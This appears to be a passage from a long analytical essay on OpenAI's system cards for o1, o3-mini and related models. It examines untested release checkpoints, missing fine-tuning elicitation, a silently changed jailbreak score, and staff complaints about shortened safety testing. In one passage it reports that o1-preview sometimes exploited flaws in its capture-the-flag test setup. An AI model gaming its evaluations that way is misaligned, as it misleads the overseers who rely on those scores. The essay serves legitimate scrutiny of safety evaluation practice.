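| GPT-4o with Ranger's browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Ranger's browser | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| o1, with or without safety training | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| o3-mini without safety training, with Ranger's browser | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| o3-mini with safety training, with Ranger's browser | 0% | 92% | 0% |

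OpenAI labels these figures both as pass@10 and as success rates over ten attempts. They can't be pass@10 in the usual sense, because on a single task, one success in ten attempts would give a pass@10 of 100%. The 10% for fine-tuned GPT-4o most likely means it succeeded once in ten attempts.

The row shows very little about what fine-tuning can do. OpenAI did not describe the training data, the amount of training or the scaffold, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning was for biology, computer use or something else. There is also no row for ordinary GPT-4o under the same conditions. OpenAI's comment on the result was that the model "can occasionally complete a task, but often gets derailed".

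Fine-tuned GPT-4o is the only model in any of the three cards that completed the AlphaFold task, and the other 15 rows in the o3-mini card all show 0%. Fine-tuning may have given an older model an ability that newer ones lacked, but a single success is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model was better than any particular other model, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

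The fine-tuned GPT-4o row doesn't show how a fine-tuned o1 would have performed either. With no reported fine-tuning, o1 fetched the genome file in 83% of attempts, while fine-tuned GPT-4o never did. The two models had different strengths, so training that helped GPT-4o a little might have helped o1 a lot or not at all.

The same three numbers appear in the September, December and January cards. OpenAI also repeated its comment about the model getting derailed and did not add a result for a fine-tuned o3-mini. It probably carried the old result forward each time, so the row is evidence of only one experiment. OpenAI attributes no other result in the three cards to a specially fine-tuned model, whether in hacking, persuasion, autonomy or the rest of biology.

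### What "custom model training" could mean

All three cards nevertheless include a general statement that OpenAI tried various ways to elicit capabilities, "including custom model training, scaffolding, and prompting where relevant". The GPT-4o card has a shorter version that mentions "custom training where relevant". A quick reader could take this statement as confirmation that OpenAI kept its promise.

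The sentence could be true without any task-specific fine-tuning of the new model. The pre-mitigation models had their own post-training, which is a form of custom model training. In the o1 and o3-mini cards, OpenAI says that it aims to test the "worst known case", a phrase from version 1, including through "custom post-training", which could also describe training a model only to stop refusing. The sentence would also be true of the fine-tuned GPT-4o. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned o1 for some tests and left the results out.

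OpenAI had reasons to publish such a result if it had one. It published failures, including many scores of 0% and the poor results of fine-tuned GPT-4o, so a disappointing score would be a weak motive for leaving it out. It also described its other methods in detail, giving the operating system, the number of attempts and the limit of 60 rounds of tool use per attempt for the hacking tests, but it never said which test had involved custom training of a new model.

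How strongly a missing fine-tuned result suggests that OpenAI did no fine-tuning depends on how often it would publish such a result. For example, a reader might start out thinking it equally likely that OpenAI did or didn't fine-tune a new model for hacking, and expect it to publish the result 70% of the time if it did. A system card with no such result would then lower the reader's estimate that the fine-tuning took place from 50% to about 23% (0.15 / 0.65). Further cards without one would lower the estimate less than this calculation suggests, because a general policy of withholding these results would affect every card.

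OpenAI's comments on two coding tests are more direct evidence. In the December card, OpenAI wrote that better scaffolding, more computing power at the time of use "or finetuning" could probably raise o1's score on SWE-bench. It had made a similar comment about o1-preview and o1-mini. These comments suggest that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the models for that benchmark, although it could have done some earlier fine-tuning that left room for more.

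In the other test, o3-mini had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. Both versions of the model scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model was confused about the format for calling tools, because it often tried to use a tool that didn't exist, despite repeated correction and worked examples in the prompt. Briefly training the model on the correct format would have been an obvious remedy, but OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

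That zero had some bearing on the model's rating. OpenAI said o3-mini fell short of High for autonomy, the level that would have blocked its release, because it did poorly on real-world AI research tasks, and the code-change test is the one OpenAI describes in those terms. o3-mini also did worse than o1-preview in a set of machine-learning competitions, so the rating did not depend on this test alone. But OpenAI itself blamed the zero on formatting, which makes it weak evidence of whether the model could do AI research.

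In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued more broadly that the scores in the o1 card were too low on many tests to be taken seriously. OpenAI also became more cautious. In December it wrote that further prompting or fine-tuning "could" bring out behaviour beyond what its tests had found, and by January it considered this "likely".

When a system card contains no fine-tuned result, OpenAI has published no evidence there of how the model would perform after such training. It is reasonable to treat the card's scores as the product of prompting, scaffolding and a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI may still have done the fine-tuning without reporting it, and fine-tuning might not have changed the rating.

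### How OpenAI divided the o3-mini tests

Of the three system cards, OpenAI describes checkpoints most clearly in the one for o3-mini. It names two versions, a near-final checkpoint and the launched version, and explains that both came from the same base model, with "small incremental post training improvements" in between. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for the red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human judges. It says that it used the launched version for all the other evaluations.

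The division makes practical sense. The two persuasion tests take longer to repeat than an automated test, because one required 3,000 human ratings of written arguments and the other asked people which of two political messages they found more convincing. The red teaming included a public contest to break the model's safeguards, which opened on 4 January, almost four weeks before launch.

OpenAI judged that the conclusions from the earlier version "remain valid" for the released one but published no supporting scores. It could have rerun a small sample of the human ratings on the final model, or compared the two checkpoints on the automated persuasion games. OpenAI's statement alone is not very reassuring, since it had also called the changes to o1-preview slight. The risk was probably low in this case, because the near-final o3-mini was less persuasive than the current GPT-4o in the political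 test and OpenAI rated it Medium for persuasion anyway.

The division also has an exception, which OpenAI mentions only in its description of SWE-bench. It reports that o3-mini scored 61% with internal tools for editing and debugging files, in a run that used a non-final checkpoint slightly different from the launch candidate. The launch candidate scored 39% with Agentless, a simpler public scaffold. The statement that all other evaluations used the final model is therefore wrong for the best coding result in the card.

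o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, and OpenAI cited its performance on SWE-bench as the reason. With Agentless, the launch candidate scored below o1, which had 48% and a Low rating, so the Medium rating was presumably based on the 61% result.

OpenAI changed both the scaffold and the checkpoint, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the 22-point difference. If the checkpoints really differed only slightly, the scaffold probably accounts for most of it. To find out, OpenAI would have had to run the launch candidate with the same tools. Not doing so caused no obvious harm here, because OpenAI used the higher score and arrived at the more cautious rating. But it did not publish the released model's score with the better scaffold, which is the figure most relevant to whether that model was approaching High.

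OpenAI also does not say at what point in training it split off the pre-mitigation models, which can't be the launched checkpoint. Much of the evidence on weapons came from these models. Seven biologists used the pre-mitigation o3-mini for a week, and ten radiological and nuclear experts held 123 conversations with it. If OpenAI made that version from an earlier checkpoint, these studies might not reflect improvements in the launched model. A complete disclosure would identify the version that users receive and the parent checkpoint of every research variant.

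### Later cards, up to GPT-6 Astra

These findings stop at January 2025, so they can't be applied to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or the 2026 models. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, which covers an agent that gathers information and writes reports, says the company used custom scaffolds for the Preparedness evaluations. This statement confirms one kind of elicitation, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI also fine-tuned the agent for dangerous tasks or tested the launched version.

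According to the *o3 and o4 mini system card*, o3 and o4-mini were the first models that OpenAI released under version 2 of the framework, which changed the standard for judging a card. If a card issued under version 1 has no fine-tuned results, OpenAI may have broken a promise. Version 2 can permit the same omission, except for models whose weights OpenAI released, such as gpt-oss, which it did fine-tune.

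A checkpoint's name alone is also less informative for newer products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, which combines a model related to o3 with a browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. If OpenAI tested the right checkpoint without these tools, it could still underestimate the product's capabilities, much as the launched o3-mini scored lower on SWE-bench in the simpler scaffold. A useful card would therefore name the tools along with the checkpoint.

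By 2026, the GPT-6 Astra card retained one part of the o3-mini disclosure, the warning about comparison scores for older models. The warning helps readers compare Astra with its predecessors, but it doesn't identify which Astra checkpoint was used in each test.

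## The o1 system card and its correction

OpenAI launched o1 and published its system card on 5 December 2024. On several tests of dangerous capability in the card, o1 scored below its predecessor, o1-preview. Two weeks later, OpenAI added a section explaining that the Preparedness scores came from an earlier checkpoint than the one it had released. OpenAI judged that the scores still applied, but its explanation of the weakest ones suggests that the released model would have done better.

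### What OpenAI changed in the card

In the original PDF, OpenAI did not list the checkpoints it had tested. It described the tested o1 as a "near-final" model in one sentence at the end of the introduction to the Preparedness results, but didn't explain how this model differed from the released one. It also didn't identify the version it had used for the refusal and jailbreak tests earlier in the card (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around refusals).

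In the corrected web version, OpenAI names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. It used the near-final checkpoint for external red teaming and the Preparedness evaluations. It used the 5 December release for the multilingual tests and the safety evaluations, which cover refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and bias. Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and kept to a required format. A footnote dates the new section to 19 December, though the top of the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024".

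Parts of the new section seem inconsistent with the rest of the card. OpenAI says it ran the tests of o1's written reasoning on the released model, but later explains that the responses it checked for deception came from o1-preview. It says external red teaming used a single near-final checkpoint, but also reports that red teamers had "various snapshots" from October to early December. An appendix calls the model that Apollo Research tested "o1-redteam", which isn't on the list of checkpoints. The correction makes clear that the Preparedness evaluations did not use the released model, but it is less reliable about the other tests.

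OpenAI also changed a safety score without comment. The score is from StrongReject, a benchmark of jailbreaks from the academic literature, and measures how safely a model responds to the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. In the PDF, o1-preview scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.72, so the newer model looked easier to jailbreak. In the web version, o1 still has 0.72 but o1-preview has 0.66, which makes o1 look like an improvement.

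The higher figure matches the 84 out of 100 that OpenAI had advertised for o1-preview in September on one of its hardest jailbreaking tests. OpenAI may have retested o1-preview, or the new number may be a mistake. The web version appears to contain at least one mistake of that kind. It gives a bias coefficient as 0.70, but the average printed beside it is consistent only with the PDF's 0.07.

### From launch to correction

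The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel wrote on launch day that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways, according to OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time to make it more usable. This was a reasonable guess given what the card disclosed.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a different explanation, replying that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon admitted not knowing why the company hadn't communicated this better. In another thread, Roon said that the Preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the actual o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Zvi Mowshowitz collected these posts in his critique of the card.

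Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the document. The reply, which Mowshowitz attributes to Roon, was that rapid progress forced OpenAI to write more of these cards, and that the Preparedness evaluations were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what the models could do.

That is a poor reason for using an older checkpoint. A company that wants to certify a model as safe has to test the strongest version it will release, because a weaker one passes more easily. If the aim were only to show off the model, testing a weaker version would just lose some publicity.

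Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on the morning of 11 December which parts of the card reflected the full o1, and sent it a draft of his post. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December. OpenAI released an improved o1 on 17 December and corrected the card on 19 December, without explaining what had prompted the correction. The correction confirmed both of Roon's main claims, that OpenAI had tested an earlier checkpoint and that this checkpoint was worse at following instructions.

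### Where the critique went too far

Mowshowitz argued that, apart from the outside red-teaming reports, OpenAI had not published a proper card for o1. The correction supports him on the Preparedness evaluations, his main concern, but the refusal, jailbreak and factual-accuracy tests did use the release model. The outside red teamers, whose reports he exempted from his criticism, did not test the release model. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although the original PDF already described METR's model as an earlier checkpoint.

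He also asked why OpenAI couldn't at least have mentioned in the card that it was out of date. OpenAI had done so, in the card's one sentence about a near-final model. But a careful reader wrote a full draft about the card before realizing what it covered, which is good evidence that one sentence wasn't enough.

His mistake about the refusal tests made the released model look safer than the evidence did. In the PDF, the released o1 scored 0.72 on StrongReject, lower than o1-preview. He thought this wasn't the released model's score and hoped that "the real o1" had reversed the decline. The released model also did slightly worse than o1-preview on OpenAI's harder set of refusal tests, scoring 0.92 against 0.934.

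Mowshowitz called the hacking results obsolete and said they told us "nothing" about o1, which is too strong. The near-final checkpoint shared a base model with the release, so its successes are decent evidence of the release's minimum capabilities. Its failures are much weaker evidence of what the release couldn't do. He was more measured about the risk ratings. He thought o1 might deserve Medium in more areas than OpenAI had found, but would have been surprised if it deserved High, the level that would have blocked its release. He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to miss a High rating in a later model.

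### Why the hacking scores probably understate o1

The scores below are pass@12 on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

| Level of challenge | o1, near-final checkpoint | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 46% | 50% |
| Collegiate | 13% | 25% |
| Professional | 13% | 16% |

In both versions of the card, OpenAI attributes the difference "largely" to o1-preview's better instruction-following. In the correction, OpenAI also says it improved instruction-following between the near-final checkpoint and the release. If both statements are right, the released o1 should have scored higher than the checkpoint in the table.

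This makes it hard to accept that the earlier results apply to the release, at least if that means the release would have scored about the same. OpenAI may have meant only that the rating would stay at Low. That is easier to defend, because OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low despite its higher scores, so o1 could have matched those scores without reaching Medium. But if o1 was also the better reasoner, as OpenAI presented it, fixing its instruction-following might have raised its scores well above o1-preview's. OpenAI published no hacking score for the release, so nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

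"Better format following" can matter in hacking because small errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a challenge takes all 60 rounds and one badly formatted command ruins the attempt. A model that formats 95% of its commands correctly has a 4.6% chance of completing an attempt without a formatting error (0.95^60). Over 12 attempts, its chance of at least one error-free attempt is about 43%. If it formats 99% of its commands correctly, that chance is almost 100%.

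The real effect was surely smaller. OpenAI reports that o1 could correct mistakes in its code, many challenges need far fewer than 60 rounds, and a model can format every command properly and still miss the key idea. OpenAI observed some failures in which o1 stuck with a strategy that wasn't working or overlooked an essential insight, and better formatting would not have helped with those.

The gap between the two models may also be partly due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of challenges at each level, but if it had about 35 collegiate ones, a difference of 12 percentage points would be about four challenges. o1-preview also sometimes exploited flaws in the test setup, which OpenAI did not see o1 do, so a little of o1-preview's lead might not reflect hacking skill. These doubts make the comparison with o1-preview less precise, but the score for the released model is still missing.

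The pattern was similar on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. With ten attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them. The near-final o1 scored 13 percentage points lower, and the pre-mitigation o1 scored 10 points lower. With a single attempt, o1 and o1-preview scored about the same. Roon specifically said the release should beat these scores.

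On the tests where OpenAI used the released o1, it usually outscored o1-preview instead of trailing it. It scored higher in all 15 languages on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, though often by only about one percentage point. Answering multiple-choice questions is far less demanding than an hour of debugging, so this comparison can't show how the released model would have done at hacking.

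### Further signs of weak elicitation

OpenAI could have tested the released model and still underestimated its capabilities. One sign of this is that results in the laboratory automation test, which also included the fine-tuned GPT-4o, depended heavily on the model version and the scaffold, for instance when the model had to look up the genome file in a public database.

| Model and scaffold | Database lookup | DNA order |
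|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with safety training, custom scaffold | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview without safety training, custom scaffold | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview with safety training, Ranger's browser | 0% | 10% |
| o1 with safety training, custom scaffold | 83% | 0% |
| o1 with safety training, Ranger's browser | 17% | 0% |
| o1-mini with safety training, custom scaffold | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini with safety training, Ranger's browser | 0% | 100% |

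The version of o1-preview without safety training probably failed the task because its post-training was different. This version was supposed to represent the worst case, but its score of 0% is weak evidence of whether the underlying model could do the task, since a closely related model succeeded every time.

The scaffold made just as much difference. With safety training, o1-preview went from 100% on the database lookup in a custom scaffold to 0% in Ranger's browser, while the same change of scaffold took o1-mini from 0% to 100% on the DNA order. If OpenAI had used only one of these scaffolds, it would have concluded that one of the models couldn't do a task it could do reliably. Using both was good practice. But o1 scored 0% on the DNA order in both, although the smaller o1-mini and the older GPT-4 Turbo completed it every time in Ranger's browser. Another scaffold might well have brought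 o1 up to their level.

OpenAI describes these numbers as success rates over ten attempts, but ten attempts can't produce 83% or 17%. Those figures fit six or twelve attempts, so OpenAI may not have tested every model in the same way.

The autonomy tests had a related weakness. For tasks such as setting up a server, OpenAI used "a simple tool harness written for o1‑preview and o1‑mini", which extracted tool calls from the model's written answer. OpenAI does not report adapting this harness to o1, so a checkpoint with known trouble following formats was using a harness written for other models. On SWE-bench, OpenAI made up for o1's lack of file-editing tools by using Agentless, which was the best public scaffold when OpenAI first set up the test. METR tested another early checkpoint and saw a large gain from adapting its scaffold.

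### Versions of o1 that the card leaves out

OpenAI was already replacing the 5 December release of o1 when it corrected the card. On 17 December, OpenAI (2024) announced a "new post-trained version" in *o1 and new tools for developers* and planned to move ChatGPT to it soon. It said this version maintained the capabilities it had evaluated in the system card. Two days later, it added a footnote to exclude the new version and any later updates from the card's scope.

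The new version scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 40.9% for the near-final checkpoint, a gain equivalent to 40 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI reports the same 41.3% for o1-preview in the announcement and the card, so it probably used the same method for both. OpenAI didn't publish a score for the 5 December release, so the gain could have come before that release, after it, or partly in each period.

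On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, however, the share of correct answers fell from 47% for the 5 December release to 42.6% for the 17 December version. o1-preview scored about 42% in both documents, which again suggests that the test hadn't changed much. A later checkpoint can evidently lose some ability in one area while it gains in another, so OpenAI needed to run the tests again to find out whether the release was better at everything.

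The exclusion mattered most to developers. The 17 December version was the first full o1 that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets developers build a model into their own software. It came with function calling, which lets a model use outside tools directly. Someone building a hacking agent with o1 would have found this version more useful than the one in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had tested its predecessor's hacking without built-in function calling. The card has a section on the risks of letting developers give o1 their own instructions through the API, but the footnote excludes the version those developers received.

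Neither version of the card mentions o1 pro, which OpenAI launched alongside o1 and which uses more computing power on each answer. The September card for o1-preview and o1-mini predates o1 pro, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate card for it. The statement that comes closest to covering o1 pro is that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models".

OpenAI's own comments imply that o1 pro could be more capable than o1. OpenAI listed longer runs among the things that might bring out abilities its tests had missed, and it expected extra computing power at the time of use to improve o1's coding. But in the hacking tests, o1 had 12 attempts and any success counted. That already uses a lot of computing power, so o1 pro might not have done much better. There is less reason to think so for tests with a single attempt, such as SWE-bench.

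### OpenAI's case for relying on the earlier results

OpenAI's published argument is only a few lines long. OpenAI said that the near-final checkpoint and the release had the same base model, and that the changes between them were "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions. It "determined" that the earlier results applied, but didn't describe how it reached that conclusion.

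There are good reasons for this position. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in base training, and brief training in following instructions is unlikely to teach it virology. In a recent precedent, the final o1-preview had improved on its own near-final checkpoint, but OpenAI found that the gain in coding did not change the model's Low rating for autonomy. By December, the public had been using o1-preview for 12 weeks, so a successor with similar abilities would have added little new danger.

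The way OpenAI divided the tests was also sensible up to a point. The last stage of training can easily change how a model refuses, so the refusal tests were the most important ones to run on the released model. Studies with human experts are slow and expensive, and repeating them for every late checkpoint would delay a launch by weeks. But the hacking challenges and SWE-bench are automated, so this doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't repeat them. Even a sample of them would have given it some evidence for its judgement.

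Sharing a base model is also a weaker guarantee for o1 than it would be for an ordinary chatbot, because much of what distinguishes a reasoning model comes from reinforcement learning after base training. After o1-preview's late 13-point gain in coding, OpenAI knew that post-training could produce large improvements even when a rating stayed the same.

In the o1 system card, OpenAI also described its Preparedness evaluations as a lower bound. The Safety Advisory Group gave the safety-trained o1 the same overall ratings as the pre-mitigation model, so refusals did not lower its ratings.

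Calling the evaluations a lower bound is honest, but it can't support the claim that the results carry over. As Mowshowitz objected, judging a model safe requires an upper bound. Giving both models the same ratings adds caution, since a determined user may get past refusals, but it doesn't correct for a test that underestimated capability.

### How far o1 was from the next risk level

Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model rated High after mitigations. Whether raising o1's rating by one level would have blocked its release therefore depended on the category.

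| Category | Rating of the released o1 | Next level up | Would that level have blocked release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | No |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | No |
| Chemical and biological threats | Medium | High | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | Low | Medium | No |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | Yes |

The most likely underestimates are in cybersecurity and autonomy, where a model has to use tools correctly over many steps. OpenAI doesn't publish a score that would count as Medium in either category, so the distance to Medium is unclear. In cybersecurity, its standard is whether a model sufficiently advances the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities, which leaves a lot to judgement. o1-preview scored 25% on collegiate challenges, which was not enough for Medium. If the released o1 scored somewhat higher than o1-preview, it could plausibly have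 been Medium, but there is no evidence of an improvement large enough for High.

In the autonomy evaluations, o1 did not complete any of the main tasks, such as renting a computer with a powerful graphics chip. It occasionally passed the automatic grader on two of them, but OpenAI's staff checked those attempts and found major parts missing. OpenAI kept o1's Low rating in January 2025, when it raised the model's reported SWE-bench score. But it has not published o1's score with the better tools it used for o3-mini, which it rated Medium, so o1's distance from Medium is known only with the weaker tools.

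A Medium rating for cybersecurity wouldn't have stopped o1's release, but it would have had some practical effect. OpenAI responded to the Medium ratings for weapons and persuasion by adding new refusal training and increasing monitoring. If o1 also deserved Medium for cybersecurity, OpenAI may have released it without comparable safeguards against its use for hacking.

An error could have been much more serious for chemical and biological threats, since the next level was High. The best evidence against High comes from experts who used the pre-mitigation o1 to work through 34 scenarios for designing new weapons. They rated 22 scenarios Medium and 12 Low, and found no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new threats that would work. Poor instruction-following probably affected these sessions less than the automated hacking tests, because people can rephrase a request that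 a model fails to follow.

The question-and-answer tests in biology are less reassuring. Judges preferred the pre-mitigation o1's answers to those of human experts 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% of the time for how easy they were to carry out. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, o1 scored 33–34%, four or five points below the average expert. o1-preview had gained about eight points on a similar test between its near-final and final checkpoints, so a gain of the same size could have taken o1 past the average expert. That alone would not have raised o1's rating to High. OpenAI rated it Medium mainly because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack, and better formatting would not change that.

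OpenAI rated the released o1 Low for radiological and nuclear threats, after it refused every prompt that experts had judged Medium or High. Experts initially rated 4 of 42 conversations with the pre-mitigation model High, but further reviewers lowered all four ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no access to classified information and could not test some steps of weapons development. These limits would have applied equally to the release checkpoint.

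On persuasion, human judges placed o1's arguments at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writing. OpenAI treats anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. It does not equate that threshold with a High rating, but it cited o1's failure to outperform top human writers as a reason for rating it below High. Late improvements in instruction-following might have raised the score by a few points, but the added danger would still have been small, because GPT-4o, already in wide use, narrowly beat the pre-mitigation o1 in a direct comparison of political messages.

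## What former staff said and how OpenAI replied

In April 2025, almost four months after OpenAI corrected the o1 card, people involved in testing its models complained to the press. On 11 April, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers now had days instead of months, that OpenAI had run its promised customised tests only on older models, and that it was evaluating checkpoints that differed from the models it released. OpenAI responded to all three claims, though only the one about time clearly came from people describing their own experience.

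### Who the sources were

The newspaper cited eight people. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes them as familiar with the matter, which could include people who had only heard about the deadlines from colleagues. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), an article on a games-security company's website, describes all eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers. At least one was a tester, because the article quotes someone who was working on o3 at the time and called the new schedule "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

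The sources said they had six months to test GPT-4 before its release and found worrying capabilities only after two months. They said OpenAI had cut the testing time to less than a week for o3.

Some outlets exaggerated the story. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that, according to some researchers, OpenAI was no longer rigorously testing its models for risks such as biological weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the o3-mini card, published ten weeks earlier, for which seven biologists had spent a week with the model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported more narrowly that OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, which need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, but had run them only on older, less capable models. This account fits the cards better.

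OpenAI's replies were short. The Decoder gives the ones on fine-tuning and checkpoints in paraphrase, so not much should hang on their exact wording.

| Charge | OpenAI's reported reply |
|---|---|
| Testers get days instead of months | Automated tests have made the work more efficient, and OpenAI balances speed and thoroughness well |
| OpenAI ran customised tests only on older models | No standard exists for methods such as fine-tuning; OpenAI follows best practice and documents it openly |
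| OpenAI evaluates checkpoints that differ from the released models | The checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models |

### Whether faster tests can replace longer ones

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. He was well placed to know how the tests ran, but he was also defending his own department. In the reported replies, OpenAI doesn't dispute that testers had less time than before.

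Automation answers part of the criticism. A computer can grade hundreds of hacking challenges in hours, so a test that once took staff weeks may now take only a day or two. But an automated test can detect only what its designers thought to look for, so automation does less to answer the GPT-4 example, in which people worked with the model for two months before they found something worrying.

OpenAI could fairly respond that the GPT-4 testers started almost from nothing. Later teams inherited their questions, scaffolds and experience, and might find in two weeks what had taken two months. Settling this would require a schedule for each model showing which tests ran, for how long, and which ones OpenAI shortened or dropped. Neither the reported replies nor the complaints include one.

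The complaint about time wasn't new. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cited a 2024 report that the safety team had little time to test GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," a source said of that launch. This source was also anonymous and could be one of the eight. But similar complaints about two launches, roughly a year apart, make it less likely that the problem was limited to o3.

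The sources blamed competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later criticized version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, gave a similar account under his own name. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that when a rival allowed some use of its AI without a particular guardrail, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would too. Adler saw this happen, but he was talking about rules for customers, so his account makes the sources' explanation more plausible without confirming anything about test schedules. On another podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), he said more generally that no AI company's safety practices are what it would choose if it had no competitors.

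A few days after the Financial Times story, the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The spokesperson suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair" and pointed to version 2, which OpenAI had published that day.

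This reply doesn't address how long anyone had to test o3, because it cites a policy for future testing. Citing that policy against the charge about fine-tuning was especially awkward, since OpenAI had just removed the policy's general promise to fine-tune.

On 16 April, five days after the story appeared, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models. He argued that safety shouldn't put a company behind its competitors. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would gain by rushing. However, a minimum period would do little to improve elicitation if testers spent the extra weeks running the same weak tests.

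### Adler's essay on fine-tuned models

Adler is the most informative named source on fine-tuning because he once ran this kind of work. He joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety, then led the deployment of GPT-4 up to its first approvals for early use. He then moved to the governance team, where he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, led the dangerous-capability evaluations. He wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he had designed some of the industry's first evaluations for bioweapons capabilities.

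His inside knowledge is limited. By his own account, he ended up doing more focused research on AI agents and on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work). *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 28 January 2025 that he had left the company, so he couldn't have watched the final tests of o3. He may also have had no part in those of o1.

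In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), published before the Financial Times story, Adler argued that companies were failing to test one important kind of model, versions specially trained to show how far a model can be pushed on a dangerous ability such as designing a novel bioweapon. As a result, he wrote, companies were underestimating the risks, though people might assume that they run safety tests on the most capable versions of their models.

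Adler found that only OpenAI, among the companies he compared, had committed to this standard, and he called its vision "truly laudable and great". This makes the criticism of OpenAI look a little unfair, because its rivals could skip the same tests without breaking a promise. Adler said all the leading companies should run the tests, and that those unwilling or unable to do so yet could still make many middle-ground improvements.

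He wrote that, from his review of public reports, it was "not clear" that OpenAI was following through on its promise. This is a weaker claim than saying that OpenAI never ran the tests. He put it more strongly when he criticized version 2 in April, but he explained his evidence in the essay, and public reports can't establish that OpenAI never ran a test internally.

A former head of this work based his essay on public reports, which anyone can check. He may have known more but had a duty of confidentiality, or he may not have known what happened after he changed jobs. His experience adds weight to his judgement that such tests are feasible and worth running.

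The same caution applies to the Financial Times' finding. The Decoder illustrates it with the o3-mini card, where the only result from a fine-tuned model is for GPT-4o. If the newspaper relied on the same cards as Adler, the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. An insider may also have confirmed the finding, which would make the evidence much stronger, but The Decoder doesn't attribute it to one.

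Another former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", so it was never clear which promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them, or which staff were responsible. If this experience was common, it is worrying, because a company can easily miss a commitment that its own staff can't trace. It also weakens testimony from any employee outside the responsible team, who might not have heard about a fine-tuned o1 even if OpenAI had trained one.

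One reader of the essay objected that nobody has yet created the most capable version of a model when it is released, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. Adler agreed that scaffolding matters and that the objection was generally right, but added that companies sometimes already have versions specialised for a domain and "don't seem to be testing these anyway". The usual excuse of cost largely doesn't apply to those versions, because the company has already paid to train them. Adler named no company or model, so his comment is more a lead for an auditor to follow up than a finding about OpenAI.

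### What colleagues expected in 2022

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, commented under Adler's essay that he was "surprised and sad" that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm. He recalled that almost three years earlier, when his team was starting work on dangerous-capability testing in 2022, he had warned that all of it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part. He wrote that everyone had agreed that fine-tuning would come and that weaker methods would do in the meantime.

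Kokotajlo was recalling conversations first-hand. His account suggests that people doing the early work regarded prompting as a temporary substitute for fine-tuning at least a year before OpenAI wrote fine-tuning into version 1. It therefore seems less likely that the December 2023 promise was added by someone who hadn't considered what fine-tuning would require. But Kokotajlo didn't say who had agreed or whether they could commit the company. Nor did he claim to know which tests OpenAI ran later, as he was reacting to a chart in Adler's essay.

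"Worse than useless" is also too strong, because even a weak test can reveal a danger. He was presumably worried that companies would treat a low score as evidence of safety.

City AM's coverage of the Financial Times story also quotes Kokotajlo saying that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do, and that they were "all in a rush". California later passed an act requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so his remark about the law is less true now.

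### The reply that fine-tuning has no standard

OpenAI gave two answers to the charge about fine-tuning. The first, that no standard exists, was accurate in April 2025 and is partly persuasive. Two competent teams could choose different training data, use different amounts of computing power and get different scores, and a half-hearted attempt might produce a reassuring score that didn't reflect what the model could do.

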